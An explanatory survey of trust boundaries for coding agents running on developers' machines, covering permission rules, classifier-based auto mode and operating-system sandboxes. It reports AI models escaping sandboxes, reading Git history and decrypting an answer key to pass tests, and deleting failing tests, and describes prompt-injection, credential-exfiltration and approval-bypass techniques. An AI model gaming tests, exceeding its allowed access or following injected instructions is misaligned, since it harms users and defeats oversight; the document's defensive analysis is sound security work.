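# Trust boundaries for AI coding assistants that run on a developer's own machine

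## Local coding agents and their trust boundaries

A local coding agent is an AI programming assistant that runs on a developer's own computer, under the developer's user account, and can read and change files, run commands and use the network to finish a task. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developer starts the agent in the project folder, which holds the software under development and which products also call the workspace. The host is the rest of the machine, outside whatever confines the agent. It includes the developer's other programs and the passwords and keys in the home directory.

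A coding agent must be able to run commands to be of much use for programming, and if it can run a project's tests, it can usually run many other commands too. Security work on these products therefore centres on where to place a trust boundary, the point beyond which the system checks behaviour instead of assuming it is good.

### One request, step by step

When a developer types "fix the failing test", two components handle the request. The model is a neural network, usually on the vendor's servers, that takes in text and produces text. The agent program, or harness, is ordinary software on the developer's machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's agent. The program sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the current folder. The model returns either a closing message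 or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. The program carries out the call, appends the output to the earlier text and sends it all back. This repeats until the model returns a closing message, possibly after hundreds of calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks this same task into six steps: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The important question for trust boundaries is whose authority each step uses.

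The model has no authority on the machine. Its tool call is only text until the agent program acts on it, and OpenAI's *Local shell* documentation warns people who build their own agents to confine or filter commands before passing them on. Claude Code adds a check at this point. In manual mode, an approval prompt asks the user to allow a particular edit or command. In auto mode, the usual starting mode as of November 2026, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky.

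Once the call is through, the agent program starts a shell, and the shell starts the test runner. Both run as the developer. The test runner loads and executes the project's test files, so code written by colleagues or strangers also runs as the developer. The test runner's output goes back to the model. The agent program generally reads and edits source files directly, without a shell, again as the developer. If the developer also wants the fix committed, the agent program starts Git, which records the project's history. Git reads the repository configuration, which is stored with that history, and some of its settings name other programs for Git to run. Those programs also run as the developer.

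The authority stays the same throughout, but the source of the text or code that directs it changes from the developer to the model, then to the people who wrote the tests, and then to whoever configured the repository.

### Why the agent can do whatever the user can

Under the rules in the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, every process carries user and group identifiers, which the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses to decide which files the process may open. A child process receives copies of its parent's identifiers. By design, then, the shell, Git and the test runner that an agent starts pass every check that the developer would pass. The identifiers don't record whether a person typed a command or a model produced it after reading a web page. Windows similarly separates accounts, which stops one user from tampering with another's data but does not protect a user from a program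 that the same user has started.

This concern predates language models. Jordan (1987), in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, called it a fundamental flaw that most systems grant access by user identity alone, because any program a user runs then inherits that user's access. In her example, a dishonest user, Drake, writes a useful utility, and an honest user, Doe, runs it. The utility does its job but also copies Doe's private file to a place where Drake can read it, without breaking any access rule. Jordan concluded that such rules restrain honest users and should not be the only protection where the threat is high. One remedy she described was to give each process a small domain containing only the objects it needs, which is close to what a sandbox does now.

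Coding agents make Doe's position somewhat worse. Drake had to hide his function in the program before Doe ran it. An agent with no hidden function can still follow instructions in text that it reads during the session, so an attacker can supply the function in plain English after Doe has started the agent. The agent also has broad access from the start. Anthropic says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

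### Guarantees and tendencies

Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to decide which Windows flaws warrant a security update. They define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. Microsoft lists the boundaries it intends to defend. It also lists features that help but have limits by design, and by default it does not issue a security update when someone bypasses one of them. User Account Control, the Windows dialog that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, is one of these features.

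According to *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Microsoft stopped treating that dialog as a boundary before it shipped, because an internal team had shown it to be indefensible, but kept it because it still did some good. The post objects to the idea that a boundary exists only where a company has committed to defending it, and favors having companies either defend the boundaries they draw or abandon them publicly.

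The precedent is awkward for coding agents because their most visible safeguard is also a consent dialog. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a survey of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security firm NCC Group, Plaskett (2026) notes that before this research it was hard to tell which attacks the vendors regarded as boundary violations and which they regarded as the product working as designed.

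Some protections are guarantees, which hold whatever the model does, and others are tendencies, which usually hold. A kernel rule that blocks a process from opening a password file is a guarantee, whereas even a very reliable model only tends to ignore a web page's instruction to open it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes much the same distinction between training and classifiers, which shape what an agent tends to do, and the environment, which sets a hard limit on what it can reach.

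These tendencies can be strong. On a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Anthropic reports that single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, no longer its newest model, about 0.1% of the time. With 100 attempts, each adapted to the last, the figure was 5 to 6%. Auto mode caught roughly 83% of overeager actions before they ran. Human review is also fallible. Users approved some 93% of approval prompts, and Anthropic says they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that a harmful request arrives in the middle of a long run of harmless ones.

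A guarantee has to hold even if the attacker already controls the model, the agent program and any code the agent writes. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) examines what still holds under this assumption. Even those guarantees depend on a sound kernel and on someone having drawn the trust boundary around the right things.

Users cannot always tell from a product feature which kind of protection it offers. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder. Anthropic points out that this boundary is only a prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. To prevent this, the user has to turn on the command sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the commands an agent starts and their child processes.

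### Where harm comes from

Attacks from hostile repositories and web pages get most of the attention. They usually rely on prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that steers it to act against its user's wishes. This works because the model receives the developer's request and the contents of files in one long prompt. Labels mark where each part came from, but nothing forces the model to weigh them properly. Suppose the failing test prints an error message that ends by telling AI assistants to copy the project's passwords into its public documentation. A model may comply, even though a person would find the instruction odd. Defences make that less likely, but Commey notes that attackers who adapt to them keep getting through. Vetting the tool that fetched the text does not help much either, because a sound connector to a code-hosting site will still deliver a poisoned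 file.

Users can also create risk, either by carelessly approving a destructive command they don't understand or by being deceived. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like ordinary setup work but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. One prompt in one exercise is too little to establish a general rate, but Anthropic's explanation applies widely. It says its model-level defences check an action against what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. It adds that a human contractor would have done the same. Blocking the outgoing traffic or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the transfer.

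The remaining source is a model taking a route to its goal that nobody requested, which can happen without an attacker or a mistake by the user. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test. In one case, a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. A milder example would be a model that deletes a failing test when asked to fix it. More capable models may not solve this problem. In Anthropic's experience, they make fewer blunders but are also better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

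A safeguard that works against one of these sources can be nearly useless against another. The trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts a folder's contents when they first open it, lets the user reject a hostile repository, but it does not protect against a malicious web page that the agent fetches later. An approval prompt may catch an unexpected action by the model if the user reads it, but a user who already believes an attacker's story will probably approve the action.

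### Links, hooks, names and objects

Several ordinary features of files and tools make it hard to tell what an action will affect. A symbolic link, for example, is a file system entry that redirects any program that opens it to another path. The Linux man-pages' *symlink.7* describes it as a pointer to another name rather than to an underlying object. If `config.txt` is a symbolic link to `.env`, a file in which many projects keep their passwords, a program that opens `config.txt` gets the passwords. The link can also point outside the project folder, such as to a file in the home directory.

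A hook is a command that Git or an agent runs automatically when a given event occurs. For example, a team might use a Git hook to format its code before every commit, so a developer who asks for a commit also triggers a program they didn't ask for. Agent hooks can be defined in the project configuration, which is the set of files in the project folder that tell an agent or editor what to load, allow or run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs these hooks with the user's full access, outside the command sandbox.

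Both features allow a mismatch between the name that a check inspects, such as a path or the text of a command, and the object that the action reaches, which is the file that opens or the program that runs. Anthropic gives `npm test`, the standard command for testing a JavaScript project, as an example of a trusted command that a user might allow permanently. The command runs whatever script the project's own files define for it, and the agent may be free to edit those files, so what the command does can change while the permission stays the same.

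Commey argues that many of the exploits disclosed against coding agents share this cause. If a rule against reading `.env` checks only the file's name, it won't block a request for `config.txt`, even when that name leads to the same file. Looking up the real file first is better but may still fail, because another process can swap the file between the check and the use (the check-to-use gap). This cause does not explain the emailed prompt in Anthropic's exercise, which required only that a user be willing to paste it and involved no disguised file.

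### Where should the boundary lie?

Products combine several safeguards, so the dispute is mostly about which one must hold when the others fail. One answer is the user's decision to trust a folder. The vendor must ensure that nothing from the folder runs before the user accepts it, and after that the user is responsible for what the folder's configuration does. A second is the command sandbox, in which the operating system confines the agent's commands regardless of what the folder contains or what the model produces. A third is to run the agent on a separate physical or virtual machine, so that a compromised agent can reach only what the user has given it. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* rates this as the strongest separation. A fourth, which Commey has built as a prototype, is a broker, a small trusted program that stands between the agent and everything else and identifies the actual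 file, program or destination behind each request before allowing it.

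## The case for making the user's trust decision the boundary

Anthropic notes that the typical Claude Code user already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. Anyone who clones a project and runs its tests has trusted its authors with everything the user's account can reach. On this view, an agent that runs the same tests in the same folder adds little risk, and the user should make the security decision when choosing to work in that folder.

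To be useful, an agent also needs the developer's tools. It can't deploy a website without the deployment credentials, or investigate a database bug without access to the database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* rates sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation.

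The user is also usually better placed than the vendor to decide whether to trust a folder. Legitimate and malicious build scripts both download programs, write outside the project folder and read credentials, so these actions alone don't distinguish them. The user usually knows whether the folder came from their own team or from a stranger who posted a link, but the vendor can't know this.

After the user decides to trust a folder, approval prompts and the model's own behavior control what the agent does. The case for making that decision the boundary therefore depends on how well the prompts and the model work, because an agent in a trustworthy folder can still misread its task or fetch a hostile web page.

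### What vendors fix and what users accept

Plaskett described how responsibility was divided between vendors and users of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in May 2026. Vendors are responsible for protecting files outside the project folder and for making their sandboxes and network controls work, while users are responsible for securing the environment in which they run the agent.

Responsibility passes from the vendor to the user when the user accepts the trust prompt. If the folder's configuration launches a script that copies the user's private keys, that is a flaw for the vendor to fix if it happens before the user accepts, but the user's own risk if it happens a few seconds later. Consent has to count at some point, even if the exact point seems arbitrary, because otherwise the vendor would be guaranteeing the behaviour of every project its customers open.

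Vendors still have duties after the user grants trust. Plaskett found that they fix flaws that let a command escape the sandbox, bypass a required approval prompt, or overwrite the agent's sensitive configuration files. They also fix flaws that let an attacker connect the agent to an untrusted host. They do not consider it a flaw if an agent runs everything unchecked after the user starts it with the option that skips permission checks.

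Anthropic's own record fits this account. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of code running in Claude Code before the user had consented to anything. It fixed each by waiting until after the trust prompt to read project configuration. There is more disagreement about what accepting the prompt should authorise, which a later section discusses.

However, not all the products show a trust prompt by default. In May 2026, the command-line versions of Claude Code and Cursor did so in a new folder, but Cursor's desktop editor had the feature turned off and treated any folder the user opened as trusted. The editor ran commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code relied on its permission system instead, which brought it closer to the view described here.

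### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code's permission system has three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets an action proceed without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

Suppose a user allows all Git commands, sets `git push` to ask, and denies reading `.env`. Then `git status` runs immediately, but `git push` produces a prompt even though the allow rule also covers it. A request to open `.env` with the file-reading tool fails regardless of what the other rules allow. Because deny rules take precedence, a user can't deny a whole category and then allow one exception to it.

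When no rule matches, the permission mode determines what the agent may do. In manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask before it edits them or runs most commands. Other modes accept edits without asking, refuse anything the user has not approved in advance, or skip the checks altogether.

None of this changes what a command can do once it has started. OpenAI's open-source Codex has one setting, the sandbox mode, for what the agent can technically do, and another, the approval policy, for when it has to ask. A user who tightens only the approval policy gets more questions, but an approved command can still do everything it could before.

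### Why "read-only" is hard to judge

Users would not tolerate being asked about every command, so Claude Code runs those it classifies as read-only without a prompt. It keeps a list of these commands and the options that are safe to use with each. Classifying them is difficult because the program has to do it from the command's text, before anything has run.

Few commands are read-only in every form. `find` normally lists files, but some of its options delete them or run another program on each one. `sed` normally prints edited text, but it can also save the result to disk. `echo` only prints what follows it, but the shell can redirect that output into a file. Changing directory early in a line also changes which file a later relative path refers to.

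The agent program therefore has to parse the command much as the shell will. When the two parsers disagree, the shell runs a different command from the one the program approved. Plaskett describes a case in which Codex's checker mishandled a marker that makes PowerShell, the Windows shell, stop interpreting the rest of a line. As a result, a Git command for viewing history could write a file without approval. OpenAI fixed this by treating commands with that marker as unsupported, which is sensible when a checker can't interpret the text reliably.

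He lists ten ways to bypass approval prompts that vendors had fixed by May 2026, nine of them in Claude Code. Several involved `find`, `sed` or `echo`. He also found that Anthropic had taken care over this code and regularly removed dangerous entries from the list. There were probably so many failures mainly because the task is hard.

A stricter checker would prompt the user about any command it did not recognise. This is safer for any single command, but it produces more prompts, and a prompt only helps if the user reads it.

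### How closely users look

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier accounts. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because people may reject a plan because they dislike the design and not because it is dangerous. Still, users evidently read some of what they approve, and they seem to read more carefully when requests are infrequent and substantial, which is a point in favour of asking once per folder.

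To measure mistakes directly, a research vendor ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own machines or projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. The decline within a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout.

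Many users have given up on individual approvals. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Most of those rules allowed any command at all, or any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so those users were asked nothing after they decided to open the folder.

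Users can also supervise an agent without approving each step. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Instead of checking each step, they watch for the agent going off course. A defender of the trust decision can fairly say that people supervise competent colleagues the same way. But this kind of supervision requires the user to be watching and to notice the problem before the harmful command has finished. Anthropic expects both to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

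### Handing approvals to a classifier

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model that acts as a classifier. Reads skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that the user can review edits later through version control, though that doesn't help if another program runs the edited file first. Shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere generally go to the classifier. It also checks commands that a very broad allow rule would otherwise approve, because auto mode suspends such rules.

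The classifier works in two stages, both of which see only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and it removes tool output because hostile text usually enters there. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

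The widely quoted figure that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from a small test. Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions without proper authority, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, which is low enough for people to leave it on.

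In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier would treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A careful human reviewer would often know what the user had meant. Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as an improvement for people who had turned off the checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads each request.

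The August figures suggest that few people do. Given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. The 89% is not directly comparable to the 83%, because the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 real actions had mostly looked like reasonable problem-solving.

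Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to defeat the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to strengthen it, but the classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic never had access to.

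Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because all of these sessions had been flagged, the percentages greatly overstate how often such harm occurs in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

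### The model's own conduct

The remaining safeguard is the model's tendency to refuse hostile instructions and respect limits that nothing enforces. Models now have a very good record of resisting prompt injection. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, which had earlier been used to test Opus 4.7.

In July, Trajectory Labs ran another test, commissioned by Anthropic. It tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on every model, counting an attack as successful if the model took an irreversible harmful action, such as sending out private data. In auto mode, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each had no successful attacks in 720 attempts. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with its automatic reviewer and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer.

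All 720 attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and possibly higher because the attempts repeated the same 72 scenarios. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models under test, whereas a determined attacker would. With permission checks off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so nearly all of the resistance in this test came from the models, and the classifier could add very little.

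Models are less reliable at staying inside a boundary that has a gap. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic published on 24 November. The test gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside, such as a file or a credential. No one tells the model to leave the sandbox or gives it permission to. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

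Reaching outside is not always serious, and the test counts serious cases separately. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable authority in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The test covered more than 1,700 scenarios, and the models ran without the safeguards that products add. Anthropic cautions that the results don't show how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use.

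When the standing instructions described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. Adding auto mode and a tool for reporting holes reduced unauthorised use to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Much of the misconduct apparently happened because the limit was unclear. This supports relying on the user's decision, provided the user also tells the agent what that decision covers.

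A model may behave better when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2, where, in 43% of transcripts from behavioural audits, readings of the model's internal state linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The essay objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Those audits were separate from the sandbox test, but the same doubt applies to any good score a model earns in an artificial setting.

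### The reply: some attempts get through

The main objection to this view is that user attention and probabilistic defenses both fail sometimes, and an attacker can keep trying until they do. The benchmark results for Opus 4.7 showed that repeated attempts succeed far more often than single ones. An attacker can make many attempts with little effort by planting hostile text in many repositories.

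Combining the safeguards helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because one disguise can defeat several of them. Plaskett found that a model refused to download and run a program when the request looked like typical malware, but complied without objection when the program appeared to be part of the project's build. A tired user would probably approve the same step. A classifier also has nothing unusual to detect when the user has been tricked into pasting a prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. An accurate approval prompt can still mislead, for instance by naming a symbolic link without showing its target.

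Defenders of the trust decision can answer that sandboxes fail too, and Plaskett lists six escapes from them. But a vendor that repairs a sandbox can close that route for everyone who installs the update, whereas better training and better classifiers lower the miss rate without bringing it to zero. A miss also has different consequences, because a command that gets past the user, the classifier and the model runs with the account's full permissions, and trusting a folder does not limit what the command can read or destroy. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

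## The case for confining the agent's commands with the operating system

The command sandbox limits what a command can do once the user, the classifier and the model have all let it through. Before starting a command, the agent program gives the kernel a set of restrictions, which the kernel applies to the command and every process the command starts. If the restrictions forbid writing to the home directory, any attempt to write there fails, regardless of who asked for it or how good the reasons sounded.

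The argument for confining commands with the operating system is that the kernel handles the actual operation, while a permission rule can check only the command's text. Zed, the company behind the Zed code editor and its built-in agent, gives the example of a rule that bans every command starting with `git`. An agent can get around the rule by putting the same command in a script with another name or running it from Python. Zed concludes that such rules are reasonable guidelines for a well-behaved agent but fail against an even slightly sophisticated attacker. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, the company designed its own sandbox to withstand someone who controls every file in the project.

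A sandbox also keeps the agent on the same machine as the developer's tools. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why Cursor chose one for macOS. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, making them unsuitable for building a Mac application, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

### How the kernel confines a command

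On macOS, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed all use Seatbelt, a sandbox that Apple introduced in 2007. Apple deprecated it in 2016, but important programs such as Chrome still depend on it. The agent program writes a profile, which is a list of rules about operations such as reading a file, writing under a folder or opening a connection. It then starts the command through a utility called `sandbox-exec`, which has the kernel attach the profile before the command begins. The kernel checks each operation against the profile, and every child process inherits it. The rules can use path patterns, so one rule can protect every `.vscode` folder in the project, including one that does not exist yet.

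A command can escape a macOS sandbox through background services as well as through files. These services start programs on request, and a program started that way would run without the sandbox profile. Zed therefore lets sandboxed commands contact only the services that developer tools need. Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages that one Mac application uses to control another.

Linux has no single equivalent, so products combine several parts. Bubblewrap, which Claude Code, Codex and Zed use, starts a command in a namespace, a private view of the machine's files, users or network. It builds the view in layers:

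1. It places the real file system in the view as read-only.
2. It lays the project folder over that as writable.
3. It lays the protected files inside the project folder over that as read-only.

The command then sees the developer's home directory in its usual place, but any attempt to change it fails. Child processes get the same view. Some distributions limit who can create namespaces, because attackers have often exploited the feature. Ubuntu has done so since version 23.10, so some Ubuntu users have to install an exemption before Bubblewrap will run.

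Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. It can block whole kinds of request, such as opening certain local connections. But it can't easily filter file requests by path, so another mechanism has to enforce the rules about folders.

Landlock can restrict file access without building a private view of the filesystem. A process uses it to give up some of its own access, and the kernel applies the same limits to the process's future children. The process first declares which kinds of access to control, then adds rules that grant some of that access in particular places. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* gives the example of a rule that allows reading and running the files under `/usr`. The kernel refuses writes there unless another rule allows them. Cursor combines Landlock with seccomp and falls back to Bubblewrap where necessary.

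Sandboxing commands is harder on Windows, because its sandboxing features mostly suit browsers rather than general developer tools. On Windows, Claude Code, Cursor and Zed run their Linux sandboxes inside WSL2, a Linux environment that comes with the system, and Claude Code has no sandbox outside it. OpenAI built a native Windows sandbox, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* reports that it launches commands with reduced permissions, which their child processes inherit. Zed warns that its protection is weaker for a project stored on the Windows drive, because Linux cannot guarantee that a reference to a Windows file will keep pointing to the same file.

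### How a proxy enforces the network allowlist

A network allowlist usually contains names such as `github.com`, but a program connects to a numerical address. The usual solution is to block all connections except those to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and connects on the command's behalf.

Suppose the agent runs `npm install`, which downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs. On Linux, Claude Code runs the command in a network namespace with no outside connection, and a relay carries its traffic to the proxy. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. On both systems, environment variables give `npm` the proxy's address. When `npm` requests `registry.npmjs.org`, the proxy checks that name against the lists of allowed and denied domains before it connects.

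Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty, so the first request for a new host normally triggers a prompt. In auto mode, the agent instead names the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approval lasts only while that command runs.

Programs that ignore the proxy variables, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host. This is inconvenient, but it means a hostile program gains nothing by ignoring the proxy. A program that uses the proxy may still be able to send private data to an allowed host, since the proxy normally checks only the hostname, not the encrypted contents.

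Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file limits and network limits must be used together. Without network limits, an agent that follows an injected instruction could send an attacker the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without file limits, the agent could change a file that an unconfined program loads later, such as a shell startup file, and get network access that way.

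### One policy, four commands

A typical policy lets commands read almost the whole disk but write only in the project folder and a temporary directory. It protects some files inside the project folder and allows network access only through the proxy. Suppose the protected files include `.git/config`, where Git keeps a repository's settings, and the user has approved no network destinations.

When the agent runs `npm test`, the shell, the test runner and the project's test files all run under the policy. They can read the system's libraries and write a report in the project folder. If a test file also tries to add a line to the developer's shell startup file, the operating system blocks the write even though the developer approved the test run, and even if nobody recognised the file as hostile.

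Next the agent runs `git config user.name Doe` to set the name that will appear on commits. The command fails because it would change `.git/config`, which is in the project folder but on the protected list. This change would have been harmless, unlike a setting that names a program for Git to run, but the kernel's rule covers the whole file, regardless of what is being changed.

When the agent runs `curl https://example.com` to fetch a web page, `curl` contacts the proxy. The proxy finds no matching entry in its list of allowed sites, so the product either asks the user for permission or refuses the request. A program that tried to reach the site directly would get a network error.

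The fourth command, `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, prints the developer's keys for Amazon's cloud, and it succeeds because the policy allows reading. The command can't send the keys anywhere itself, but the agent program still sends the output to the vendor's servers for the model to read, and Anthropic points out that isolation doesn't change this. A later command could also send the keys to a destination that the user has approved.

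Users generally have to tighten the rules on reading themselves. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, but a user can name the files or block all reads outside the working directories. Claude Code can also give commands a placeholder instead of a real access token, and the proxy inserts the real one only in requests to approved hosts. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added an option that asks before the agent reads outside the project folder, but by default the agent can still read everywhere. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that let a Codex user make the project folder writable and still deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`.

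The sandbox lets commands read files broadly because compilers, package managers and test runners read from all over the disk during ordinary development work. If it blocked those reads, developers would soon get annoyed and turn it off.

### What the products do by default

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. The four products here now document their defaults in some detail, and those defaults differ considerably. In the table, the Codex row is current as of May 2026 and the other rows as of late 2026.

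| Product | Sandbox by default | What it covers | Protected from writing inside the project folder | How a command may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Shell commands and their child processes | Its own settings, hooks and similar files; shell startup files; `.vscode` and `.idea`; Git's hooks and `config` | A retry outside after a failure, with approval from the user, a matching allow rule or the classifier; or a list of excluded commands |
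| Codex | On; writable in version-controlled folders, read-only elsewhere | Commands and their child processes, and built-in file operations | All of `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Approval from the user or, if the user has chosen one, a reviewer model; or a rule for particular commands |
| Cursor | On for shell commands, where possible | Shell commands and their child processes | `.vscode`; `.cursorignore`; Git's hooks, `config` and `info/attributes`; most JSON settings for Cursor and Claude Code | The classifier reviews commands that need more access, and retries after a failure |
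| Zed | On since release 1.14 | The agent's terminal and web-fetching tools | All Git metadata | The user approves one action, the rest of the conversation or all future requests |

The trade-off is clearest in how sandboxes treat Git. Claude Code and Cursor make only selected parts of `.git` read-only, so a sandboxed agent can usually commit its work. Zed makes all of Git's records read-only, and the user can't lift that restriction for a sandboxed command, so a commit has to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar read-only rule for the whole of `.git`. These stricter designs don't need a list of the dangerous files inside `.git`, but they interrupt commits, which developers routinely ask agents to make.

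Network defaults vary too. Codex turns network access off for local commands, and Zed blocks it until the user approves a request. But Cursor's *Run Modes* lists destinations that sandboxed commands can reach by default, including `github.com`, `google.com` and the main package registries. This lets most installations run without prompting the user, but it also gives an attacker more places to try sending data.

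### Fewer prompts

Anthropic found in its internal use that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents at Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the products asked permission for different things before sandboxing, and neither figure measures how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

Fewer prompts might still make people safer. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. If the number of prompts caused that decline, users with a sandbox would probably read the remaining prompts more carefully, but neither company reports whether they do.

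The prompts disappear because the product no longer requires approval for actions inside the boundary. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, a sandboxed command can edit project files without a prompt even when the user has chosen manual mode, where the agent's own editing tool would need approval. A mistaken command could therefore destroy uncommitted work without breaking any sandbox rule. Claude Code still prompts the user about deletions it recognises as targeting critical paths, and Cursor has a separate protection against automatic deletion.

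The agent also needs to be told that it is in a sandbox. When Cursor's engineers tested theirs, the agent kept repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked. It recovered much better after they changed the output to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. They also had to teach the agent when to ask to leave the sandbox.

### Lists that must name every danger

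A sandbox profile can deny everything by default and list what a command may do, or allow everything by default and list what a command may not do. An allow-by-default profile breaks fewer tools, but its author has to anticipate every dangerous operation, including requests to services that can start unconfined programs. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an escape from an allow-by-default profile in Antigravity, Google's coding agent.

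Inside the project folder, even a strict sandbox lets the agent write to any file that isn't on a protected list, so the list has to include every file that another program on the host might treat as instructions. The vendors' lists differ. Claude Code protects the settings of two families of editors, `.vscode` and `.idea`, while the lists for Codex and Zed include neither. Cursor protects Claude Code's JSON settings as well as its own, which is sensible because many developers use both, but Claude Code's list omits Cursor's. No list could cover the source code itself, because the agent has to be able to edit it, and the developer may later run it outside the sandbox.

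Landlock makes such a list hard to enforce. Permission to write in a folder extends to everything beneath it, and no rule can remove that permission for a single file. Suess (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that should allow writing in a user's home directory but protect the `.ssh` folder inside it. *Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, his proposed change to the Linux kernel, would let a rule switch off the inheritance for a particular file or folder. It had reached an eighth version by May 2026 but was still a proposal. *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (Salaün, 2026), a summary from August, does not list it among the main additions for Linux 7.3.

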